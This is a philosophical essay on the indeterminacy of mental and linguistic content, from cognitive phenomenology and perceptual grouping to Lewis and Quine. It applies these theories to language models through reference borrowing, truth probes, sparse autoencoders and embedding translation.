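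He supports this by imagining a community of people who are physically just like us and have the same sights, sounds, mental images and inner speech, but who have no cognitive phenomenology. According to Horgan and Graham, these people's thoughts are not determinate in the way ours are. Yet the community includes counterparts of Horgan and Graham, who also say it is obvious that content is generally determinate. If Horgan and Graham's theory is true, their counterparts are sincerely reporting what seems true to them on introspection, and they are wrong. So by Horgan and Graham's own standards, introspection is highly fallible on this question.

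Horgan and Graham could answer that their cognitive experiences are evidence their counterparts lack. Someone who sees a tree has better evidence than someone who dreams of seeing one, even if both are equally confident. This is a fair reply, but it means we can't argue for determinacy just from our confidence. And if people have cognitive phenomenology, the Newtonians had it too, but it didn't give "mass" a determinate referent.

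Pautz also objects to the other two premises. Physicalists have proposed many answers to Quine and Kripke, and he says Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute these one by one nor explain why every such answer must fail, though he himself thinks the existing answers are weak. His objection to premise 3 is that it leaves out a view going back to Franz Brentano, that having a thought with a certain content is a basic fact we can't explain in other terms. On that view, a thought could have a determinate content without feeling like anything.

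David Pitt offers a different argument for cognitive phenomenology. We usually know what we are thinking without inferring it, and he thinks this is possible only if each thought has a distinctive feel. Pautz replies using the same imaginary community. One of its members sees a tomato, says inwardly "that's a round tomato", and then says without conscious inference "I believe that's a round tomato". The second remark is true, and not by accident, so it is hard to deny that this person knows what he believes.

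### Elmer and the rabbit

If cognitive phenomenology is entirely distinct from sensory phenomenology, one should be able to change without the other, just as someone can lose their hearing and still see. Pautz thinks this leads to absurd results.

In one thought experiment, a man called Elmer sees a rabbit and says "There's a rabbit". Now suppose that the feeling of thinking about a rabbit and the feeling of thinking about an undetached rabbit part are swapped in Elmer, while everything else stays the same. He still looks at the whole animal, uses all his words as before, and insists that he is thinking about the rabbit and not just a part of it. If cognitive phenomenology determines content, he is nevertheless now thinking about a rabbit part.

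In another of Pautz's examples, a man called Charlie has the feeling that supposedly goes with believing there is a picture on the wall behind him. But the words "there is a clock on the wall" run through his mind, and if someone asks him the time, he turns round to look. Pautz says Charlie doesn't believe there is a picture there. Nor would a baby who can't count believe that two plus two is four just because it had the right feeling for a few seconds.

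Defenders can say that these cases are impossible, as Charles Siewert does about a case like the baby's. Pautz then asks why they are impossible. One explanation would be that the feeling of thinking that two plus two is four consists in playing a certain role in a person's reasoning and behaviour. But that would make the theory a version of the physicalist theories its supporters reject, and they would have to answer Quine and Kripke the same way physicalists do.

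The other option is that cognitive feelings are basic but can't occur without the right sensory experiences and abilities. This view requires many unexplained necessary connections, in addition to the unexplained connections between cognitive feelings and the brain. Pautz admits that this is not a decisive objection, but he considers it a strong reason not to believe the theory.

Pautz also imagines removing cognitive phenomenology from everyone. Elmer would still attend to the whole rabbit, want it for dinner and reject Quine's alternatives. Pautz says all the evidence, from Elmer's point of view as well as ours, suggests that Elmer's thoughts would be as determinate as they are now. A defender will object that something is missing from Elmer's point of view, but its absence would not change anything Elmer sees, imagines, says or does, and Pautz reports that he can't even imagine what that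 absence would be like.

What one philosopher can imagine is weak evidence, but supporters of cognitive phenomenology also appeal to introspection, so they can't easily dismiss his report as irrelevant.

### Which comes first, feeling or content

The determinacy argument needs experience to be the source of content. But Bailey and Richards think Horgan and Tienson have shown at most that two people with the same experiences have the same narrow content. People with very different experiences might still share a content. Someone who sees green where you see red, and the reverse, might perceive the same colours as you. Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a device that pressed patterns onto blind people's backs, and perhaps they perceived what a sighted person would have seen. If different feelings can go with the same content, it is unclear why the particular feeling of an experience should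 give it its content.

Horgan and Tienson could reply that the same content always goes with the same feeling. But that would show only that feeling and content vary together, and we would still need a reason to think that the feeling fixes the content. Many philosophers accept that the two vary together but hold that an experience feels as it does because of what it represents.

Bailey and Richards find the view even less plausible for thoughts. Suppose you consciously believe that dinner will be meatloaf. You might picture a plate of meatloaf, or your grandmother, who was famous for hers, or the singer Meat Loaf. Someone else might have the same image of a plate of meatloaf while thinking that soy-loaf is healthier. So the sensory images that accompany a thought don't seem to determine its content.

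Horgan and Tienson say that when we consciously believe something, we in some sense understand how future experiences could show it to be right or wrong. Bailey and Richards answer that this explains the belief's content by its truth-conditions rather than by what it is like to hold the belief. To answer this objection, we would have to show that what it is like to hold the belief somehow includes its truth-conditions, which is what Horgan and Tienson were trying to establish.

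Appealing to cognitive phenomenology avoids the difficulty about images, since each thought would have its own feeling whatever images came with it. But Bailey and Richards think this makes it more natural to say that the content determines the feeling. Thinking "Lo, a rabbit" might feel as it does because the thought is about a rabbit. The feeling could then be a sign that the thought has determinate content, but something else would have to fix that content.

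### Attention and perceptual grouping

White agrees that phenomenology makes content determinate but doesn't believe in cognitive phenomenology. He starts with perception and tries to say which features of experience fix content. He thinks biological theories of content have the same trouble as causal ones distinguishing a thing from its parts and stages. If evolution favoured a brain mechanism because it detected horses, it also favoured a mechanism that detected undetached horse parts.

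Attention is one of the features he discusses. In an experiment by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues, people looked at a point midway between two striped patches after a brief cue had drawn their attention to one side. They had to report which way the stripes ran in the patch with the higher contrast. They tended to pick the patch they were attending to, as if attention had raised its contrast. Jacob Beck and Keith Schneider think that the attended patch merely stood out more, and that people who have to choose quickly choose what stands out. When people were asked only whether the two patches matched, attention did not affect their answers.

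White doesn't need to decide between these explanations. Both sides agree that attention changes what the experience is like. Attention also changes which properties we see things as having if Carrasco is right, and it can still select which thing our perception is about if Beck and Schneider are right. We can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, depending on how we attend to it. White suggests that we can similarly attend to a whole rabbit or to one of its parts.

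Before we can attend to a thing, the visual system has to separate it from its surroundings. Psychologists have found that we tend to see elements as belonging together if they are close to one another, look alike, lie along a smooth line, form a closed outline or move together. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges missing look like complete discs with a white triangle lying on top. The triangle seems brighter than the page around it, although it is not. White argues that this can be an illusion only if our perception represents a triangle as being there.

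A rabbit has a continuous outline, its fur is fairly uniform, and its front half goes wherever its back half goes. According to White, this is why we see it as a single lasting thing and not as a collection of parts or a series of stages. Even when we look closely at its nose, we see it as part of a larger animal.

This seems right about parts but less convincing about stages. According to the principle about movement, as psychologists usually state it, we group things that move together at the same time. That doesn't settle whether successive glimpses are of one enduring animal or of a series of closely connected stages. White thinks our visual system groups the glimpses as well, but Williams's believer in stages can agree, and it seems a rabbit should look the same on either view.

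Someone might also object that unconscious processing in the visual system does the grouping, and that the conscious experience has no effect on content. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but if they have to guess whether a line there is horizontal or vertical, they are usually right. Something in them apparently represents the line without any experience of it.

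White replies that such unconscious states determinately represent a line, rather than a collection of line parts, only because such states normally help to produce conscious perceptions of lines. This reply depends on his earlier claim that no causal or biological theory can give them determinate content. He adds that we would never have discovered the grouping principles without noticing their effects on experience. That may be true, but it concerns how we discovered the principles, and a physicalist could still say that the processing gives perception its content.

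Quine could try to reinterpret both people's reports of how things look and the psychologists' theories to fit rabbit parts. White objects that this leaves out first-person evidence about experience, which White thinks is what determines content. Neither side has much to say that would persuade the other. But White at least describes features of experience that favour whole rabbits, which is more informative than simply asserting that experience can determine content.

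### Pautz's alternative

Pautz also thinks that sensory experience is the source of determinate content. He adapts a theory of Lewis's to explain how beliefs and desires get their contents. On this theory, you have the beliefs that the best interpretation of you assigns to you. If several interpretations tie for best, you have only the beliefs that all of them assign to you.

Suppose Karl reaches for something round. He may want a round thing and believe one is in front of him, or he may want a saucer of mud and believe one is in front of him. Either pair of attitudes would make it reasonable for him to reach. Lewis's solution is that a good interpretation also has to give people beliefs that are reasonable given their evidence. Karl has a visual experience of something round, so it is more reasonable for him to believe that a round thing is there. A basic desire for a saucer of mud would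 also be unreasonable.

Pautz thinks the same principle answers Kripke, because it is more reasonable to have beliefs about plus than about quus. He also uses it to argue against the interpretation on which "dog" refers to certain numbers. Our perceptual experiences give us evidence about dogs but typically don't bear on arithmetic, so interpreting all our beliefs as being about numbers would make those beliefs unreasonable.

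For this to work, Karl's experience must already be of something round. Lewis seems to have thought that such experiences get their content from the round things that typically cause them. Pautz believes that this fails for the usual reasons, and he takes the contents of sensory experiences as basic. On his view, which he calls phenomenal functionalism, these experiences and the functional facts about Karl, including his behaviour and his links to his surroundings, determine what he believes and wants. The view doesn't require a special feeling for each thought, so the cases of Elmer and Charlie don't count against it. It implies that if beings who had never had any experiences had beliefs at all, those beliefs would be massively indeterminate.

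One drawback of the view is that Pautz needs some unexplained principles to connect the brain with sensory experience, although he hopes a handful will be enough. He also admits that nobody has said exactly what makes one interpretation better than another.

Unlike the determinacy argument, phenomenal functionalism doesn't assume that our thoughts are generally determinate, and it allows two interpretations to be equally good. Given their evidence, Newtonians come out about as reasonable whether we interpret their beliefs as being about rest mass or relativistic mass. If neither interpretation is better, it was indeterminate which quantity their beliefs were about. Beliefs about electrons could be indeterminate for similar reasons. If White is right about perceptual grouping, our experience of rabbits is evidence for whole animals and excludes their parts. Whether it also excludes rabbit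 stages depends on whether the experience itself presents a rabbit as more than a series of connected stages.

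## Which kind of indeterminacy to expect in an AI system

Pautz's view implies that beings without experiences would have massively indeterminate beliefs, if they had beliefs at all. Large language models may be such beings. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short string of characters. Engineers adjust the program's numerical settings until it predicts fairly well which token comes next in a huge collection of text. The program turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a series of layers transforms these vectors before the program predicts the next token. Many current models also take images as input.

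### What each theory predicts

Philosophers developed their theories of content for people, but each theory has consequences for language models. The table assumes that the model has no experiences.

| What fixes content | Indeterminacy in us | Indeterminacy in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only dispositions to use whole sentences (Quine) | Global | Global |
| Fit together with eligibility (Lewis) | Local | Local |
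| Conscious experience | Local | Global |
| For words, a history of use in a community | Local | Local, perhaps with more candidates |

If Quine is right, a model's words have the same permuted interpretations as ours. The content of a text-only model's words may be even less determinate. Quine's linguist could at least check whether people assent to "Gavagai" when a rabbit is present, but nobody can show a rabbit to a text-only model. The linguist's test is possible with a model that accepts images, but the indeterminacy remains, since a picture of a rabbit is also a picture of rabbit parts.

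Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use the rabbit example to argue that fluent English doesn't show that ChatGPT means what we mean by its words. They think people and AI systems need a shared conceptual structure, and they see models that combine text with images as a step towards one. A shared structure might prevent many misunderstandings, but it would not answer Quine's argument, because a permutation leaves the structure of a set of concepts unchanged.

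Lewis's theory of eligibility predicts only local indeterminacy, because swapping London and Sydney complicates a model's predicates as much as ours. But everything a text-only model has learned concerns which tokens follow which, so we could interpret all its states as being about tokens rather than cities. If this interpretation fits the model's behaviour and assigns fairly simple referents, Lewis's theory might select it. The state we associate with London would then determinately be about a string of letters. This is similar to the objection that eligibility could make "dog" refer to numbers, and Lewis's followers would have to explain why cities are better candidates than strings.

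If experience fixes content, a system without experiences has globally indeterminate content. Philosophers disagree about whether any language model has experiences, and believers in phenomenal intentionality could disagree about whether a model that did would have determinate content. Pautz thinks all determinate content comes from sensory experience, so on his view conscious thoughts would not give determinate content to a model that had no senses. Galen Strawson thinks a conscious thought can be determinately about the number 2 without any relevant causal connection. On his view, a text-only system with conscious thoughts might at least think determinately about arithmetic.

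Without experience, Kripke's problem about plus and quus also remains, because a model accepts inputs only up to a certain length.

Finally, a model's words might inherit their referents from the people who wrote its training text. "London" would then refer to London, "bald" would be as vague as it is for us, and "mass" in a faithful paraphrase of a Newtonian textbook would be as indeterminate as it was for Newton.

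### Whether a model's outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words inherit any meaning. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none.

Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has nevertheless said something false. If they are right, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means, even when every hearer would interpret it differently. They likewise judge that "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if Sita means to compare him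 with other children his age and false if she means to compare him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that all words need such intentions. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to select one. Speakers rarely think about this explicitly. On their view, our implicit beliefs about meaning consist in a system of concepts that correspond to our words, and our implicit intentions consist in the way these concepts bring about what we say.

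They give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit attitudes of this sort. Engineers choose tokens for their frequency, so many tokens are not meaningful units. The token "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. Because training adjusts a model only to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it had would be about the statistics of tokens.

The point about vectors is weaker than it seems because, although "bat" begins as the same vector everywhere, later layers combine it with information from the surrounding text. The model's internal state can therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket, though this doesn't show that either state is about bats of any kind.

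A model's sentence could still be meaningful even if nothing settles which kind of bat it is about. Newton's "mass" was indeterminate, and Field still counted many sentences containing it as true. We could say that a model's "bat" partially denotes both kinds of bat. "A bat is stuck in the window" might then be neither true nor false, but "bats are physical objects" would be true. So the examples of ambiguity support local indeterminacy at most, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their general argument to show that every output is meaningless.

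If Sita's words get their meaning from her concepts, something must make one of those concepts about flying mammals. A correspondence between her concepts and her words is not enough, because it would stay the same if we permuted what the concepts stand for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that human concepts have determinate content. If Quine were right, Sita's intentions would be indeterminate too, and they could not select one interpretation of her words. The general argument therefore distinguishes people from models only if something that models lack fixes the content of human concepts.

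### Borrowing reference from people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, had already defended the opposite view. They imagine that Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He then tells a friend in a message that Peano proved this. Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but he still refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not refer to anyone.

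Mandelkern and Linzen think a model may be more like Luke than like the ants, because its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, not just shapes. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen of text. If he learned to converse normally, most of us would say that his words referred to the things we talk about, although he had never encountered them.

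Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must intend to borrow a name's referent. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an intention to use words as one's community does, though perhaps only an implicit one like a child's. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, and claim only that isolation from the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that these models can't have even implicit intentions, and that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't settle ambiguous cases anyway.

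Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another example that is close to a permutation. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the text had the same statistical properties, engineers would have ended up with the same model. They use this example to argue against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think that a model's outputs derive meaning partly from a causal sensitivity to whether text is intelligible. The example seems to show that nothing inside the model determines which of the two languages it is producing.

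Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that result. They rely on the example of the distant planet whose inhabitants call a different liquid "water". A model that learned from English* would likewise refer to whatever speakers of English* refer to. But a model's borrowed words can hardly be more determinate than the originals, so if Quine is right about the people who wrote the training text, the model has the same global indeterminacy.

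Borrowing may also add some local indeterminacy. Mandelkern and Linzen note that a model might belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference a good deal less determinate, though the same is true of people on a smaller scale. To take one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and a model learns from text in both. "Mass" may have a similar problem, since older and newer physics textbooks use it differently.

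A conversation can often remove this extra indeterminacy. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. If a famous boxer were the dominant source, a model that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. But the score presumably came from the customer's own records, so it is natural to treat the customer as the source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also set aside cases in which a model's use of "tall" depends on what a user has just said. This is a large exception, since models mostly produce text in answer to somebody.

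*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that this inheritance can explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but argues that it does not fully describe their reference. This seems right about indeterminacy, since a history of use connects "rabbit" with stages of rabbits as well as with rabbits, unless we add something.

### "True" and "commonly asserted"

Borrowed reference would cover only a model's words. Its internal vectors don't belong to any public language, so they have no history of use in a community.

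Suppose a model has an internal feature, a measurable pattern in its vectors, that is strong for some statements and weak for others. In training, every statement for which the feature is strong is both true and commonly asserted, and every statement for which it is weak is neither. After training, we give the model statements that are true but not commonly asserted, or commonly asserted but false.

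| Statement | If the feature represents truth | If it represents common assertion | What it ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (in training) | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Paris is in Peru (in training) | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| People use only a tenth of their brains (new) | Weak | Strong | Indeterminate |
| 417 × 389 = 162,213 (new) | Strong | Weak | Indeterminate |

"Heavier than" followed the same pattern, since people before Newton used it almost only where mass and weight agreed. We can't ask those people how they would apply it where the two differ, as when comparing a rock on the moon with one on Earth, but we can run the model on new statements. Training has fixed the model's parameters, so there is already a fact about how strong the feature will be for each one.

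Suppose we find that the feature is strong for the claim about brains, weak for the multiplication, and follows common assertion in every other new case. We could conclude that it represented common assertion all along, or that it represents truth and the model mistakes popular errors for truths, as people do. Knowing what the feature does in the rest of the model would help us decide. "Commonly asserted" seems the better interpretation if the feature only makes the model more likely to repeat a statement, but the case for "true" is stronger if it makes the model use the statement as a premise in its reasoning.

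The purpose of the training gives us some reason to prefer "commonly asserted", because engineers adjust the model to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. This reason isn't decisive, since we supposed that truth and common assertion always coincided in training. If the feature followed truth in arithmetic and common assertion in medicine, neither interpretation would fit well, and it might be best to call its content locally indeterminate. In real training text, truth and common assertion sometimes differ, because the text includes popular errors along with corrections of them.

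Researchers can look for such a feature with a truth probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's vectors to separate true statements from false ones. Their choice of statements can create the same problem again. If they use only familiar truths and obvious falsehoods, a formula that detects commonly asserted statements will do as well as one that detects true ones. They can fix this by adding popular errors and unfamiliar truths. But even if a formula then separates the statements correctly, the model may not use it. To find out, they would have to use the formula to change the vectors and see whether the model's answers change.

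Image recognition has a well-known case of the same kind. A system trained to label photographs "wolf" came to rely on snow, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Demichelis (2024) says in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that "wolf" designates snow for this system, and that the system faces Quine's inscrutability of reference.

But if "wolf" designates snow, its reference is not inscrutable. A photograph of a wolf on grass can distinguish wolves from snow, while no photograph could distinguish wolves from wolf stages. The case is much more like "heavier than" than like "gavagai". Rane and colleagues also say that the label came to mean snow, but one could equally say that it meant wolves and that the system was bad at recognising them. Bergman described the same sort of choice for the frog.

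### Asking a model about borderline cases

The experiments that tested people on borderline cases would be easy to repeat with a model. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked their students twice whether bookends are furniture, and we could ask a model many times. If its answers varied, this might have little to do with its concept of furniture, because the program running the model normally picks each token partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. Engineers control how random the choice is with a setting called the temperature, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that about 0.7 or 0.8 works best. Lowering the temperature to zero would make the answers consistent but wouldn't make the concept any more exact.

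Suppose a model, asked whether something is furniture, gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Its concept of furniture might be vague. But the probabilities might also reflect that about sixty percent of writers would say yes, even if each writer had an exact rule. Because a model learns from many people, it is especially hard to tell whether its own concept is vague or the writers' concepts differ.

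These probabilities also couldn't test Field's suggestion that someone can have no confidence in either answer about a borderline case. If a model has to answer "yes" or "no", the two probabilities must add up to one, however the model represents the case.

We would learn more by asking separately about "he is tall", "he is not tall" and "he is tall and not tall", as Alxatib and Pelletier did. Given Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "tall", we would have to say whom we were comparing the man with. Even then, a model that accepted the contradiction might only be reproducing what people write about men of average height.

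### Dictionaries of features

Some researchers try to find a model's features without deciding in advance what to look for. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each of the model's vectors by adding together a few vectors from a long list called a dictionary. They then interpret each entry by examining the texts in which it is active. If this method always produced the same dictionary, we might hope that its entries were the model's concepts.

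Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Each dictionary had about 33,000 entries and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. The order of entries in a dictionary has no meaning, so they used an algorithm to pair the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its two entries had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

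Only 42 percent of the entries were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, 30 percent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, an average of about 35 percent of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these entries were easy to interpret, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

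The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the method and don't show that the model's content is indeterminate. Each dictionary may be an incomplete list of features that are all really there. The overlap increased when Paulo and Belrose trained the dictionaries for longer, and it was higher for an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies, which used that type with smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90 percent of the entries for GPT-2 were shared.

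Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes, including eight for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether it then rebuilt the model's vectors more accurately. Some entries, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the result, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something.

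Other entries in the larger dictionaries were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, because the method favours using few entries at a time and a single entry for "blue square" can replace the two for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, they trained a further autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one GPT-2 dictionary. It broke each entry into about four parts on average. When they gave another language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five entries they came from, it chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

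A dictionary with separate features for "blue" and "square" and a dictionary with one feature for "blue square" both imply that the network represents something blue and square. Choosing between them seems more like choosing between two definitions of an ordered pair, which Williams considers innocuous, than like choosing between rabbits and rabbit parts, as a Quinean might suggest. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of features exists.

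Even if the dictionaries had agreed perfectly, we would still not know what their entries were about. Leask and colleagues found an entry for Albert Einstein that broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity and things German, but also for words beginning with a capital E. Some of these parts fit the man, but the capital E part fits only his name, so the entry doesn't settle whether the model represents the world or the text.

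### Rival explanations of one network

The next result can't be due to an incomplete method, because Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks so small that the researchers could check very large numbers of explanations one by one. Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. An explanation has to specify the steps and which neurons perform them.

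In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks that each computed the network's function perfectly without the rest. Each sub-network had, on average, about 536 interpretations consistent with the activity of its neurons, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two ways of computing the function and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They tested each proposed set of neurons by changing the values at those neurons and checking whether the output changed as it should. They found 159 proposals that passed perfectly, including some for each way of computing the function.

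Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpreted sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

This is better evidence of indeterminacy than the disagreement between dictionaries, since all these explanations meet the same standards perfectly. But to conclude that the network's inner steps are indeterminate, we must also assume that nothing besides those standards makes an explanation correct. The permutation argument needed a similar assumption about whole sentences. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any parts out.

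They also found that networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This fits Bergman's idea that a state's content is less indeterminate when the state takes part in more inferences. A language model does far more than these networks, so its states may have fewer acceptable interpretations than we would expect from the counts for these networks. Nobody can check this by listing all the explanations of a language model. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 sub-networks that worked equally well in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

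They always assigned 1 to a neuron's higher activity, to avoid double-counting rival interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1. But this exchange can change which function we take a device to compute. Suppose a device's output is high only when both its inputs are high. If "high" stands for "true", it computes "and". If "low" stands for "true", it computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar device to argue that a pattern of inputs and outputs doesn't determine what it represents. If the device did nothing else, there might be no fact about which function it computed.

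### Matching two models without a key

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Two such models usually give the same passage quite different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether one could translate one model's vectors into the other's without seeing the vectors both models gave the same passage.

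Jha and colleagues trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million short passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. The translated vectors had to resemble the second model's own vectors, keep their distances from one another, and return to roughly where they started when translated back. They then tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192, counting a translation as correct if the closest vector in the second model was the one for the same passage.

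Six of the twenty pairings were easy, because the models had a common ancestor and comparing their untranslated vectors already worked almost perfectly. In the other fourteen, the untranslated vectors were useless, but the translators were correct for 82 to 100 percent of passages. The translators were much less reliable on unfamiliar material, and for one pairing the figure fell to 1 percent on medical records.

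These results count against ties like the one between i and −i. Swapping i and −i preserves the structure of the complex numbers, so given two unlabelled copies, we would have no reason to match i with i rather than with −i. If an embedding model's vectors had a symmetry of this kind, a translator would have to guess between two equally good matches and would often be wrong. The translator's success suggests that the vectors as a whole have no such symmetry, though particular regions might. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for each pairing, so they showed only that an attempt can find the right match.

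The results may also count slightly against Quine's thesis that rival translation manuals could fit all the facts about a language. A program used structure alone to produce something like a translation manual, which matched most passages correctly. But the models had all learned from human text, and matching passages is much easier than translating every sentence of an unknown language.

Jha and colleagues' results don't affect the permutation argument, because their tests compared text with text. In each test, the right answer was the other model's vector for the same passage. If "London" referred to Sydney in both models, and the references of other words were adjusted to fit, the vectors and the matches between them would be the same.

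To favour London over Sydney, we would need to compare vectors with places. Leask and colleagues mention that researchers have used simple probes to predict geographical information from a language model's vectors. Suppose one formula takes the vectors for thousands of cities and gives roughly the right latitude and longitude for each. On the swapped interpretation, the same formula would put two cities on the wrong side of the world, and we could correct it only by adding exceptions for them. If simpler interpretations are better, as Lewis held, this is a reason to think that the vector for "London" represents London. A Quinean would say that the simpler formula is only more convenient for us.
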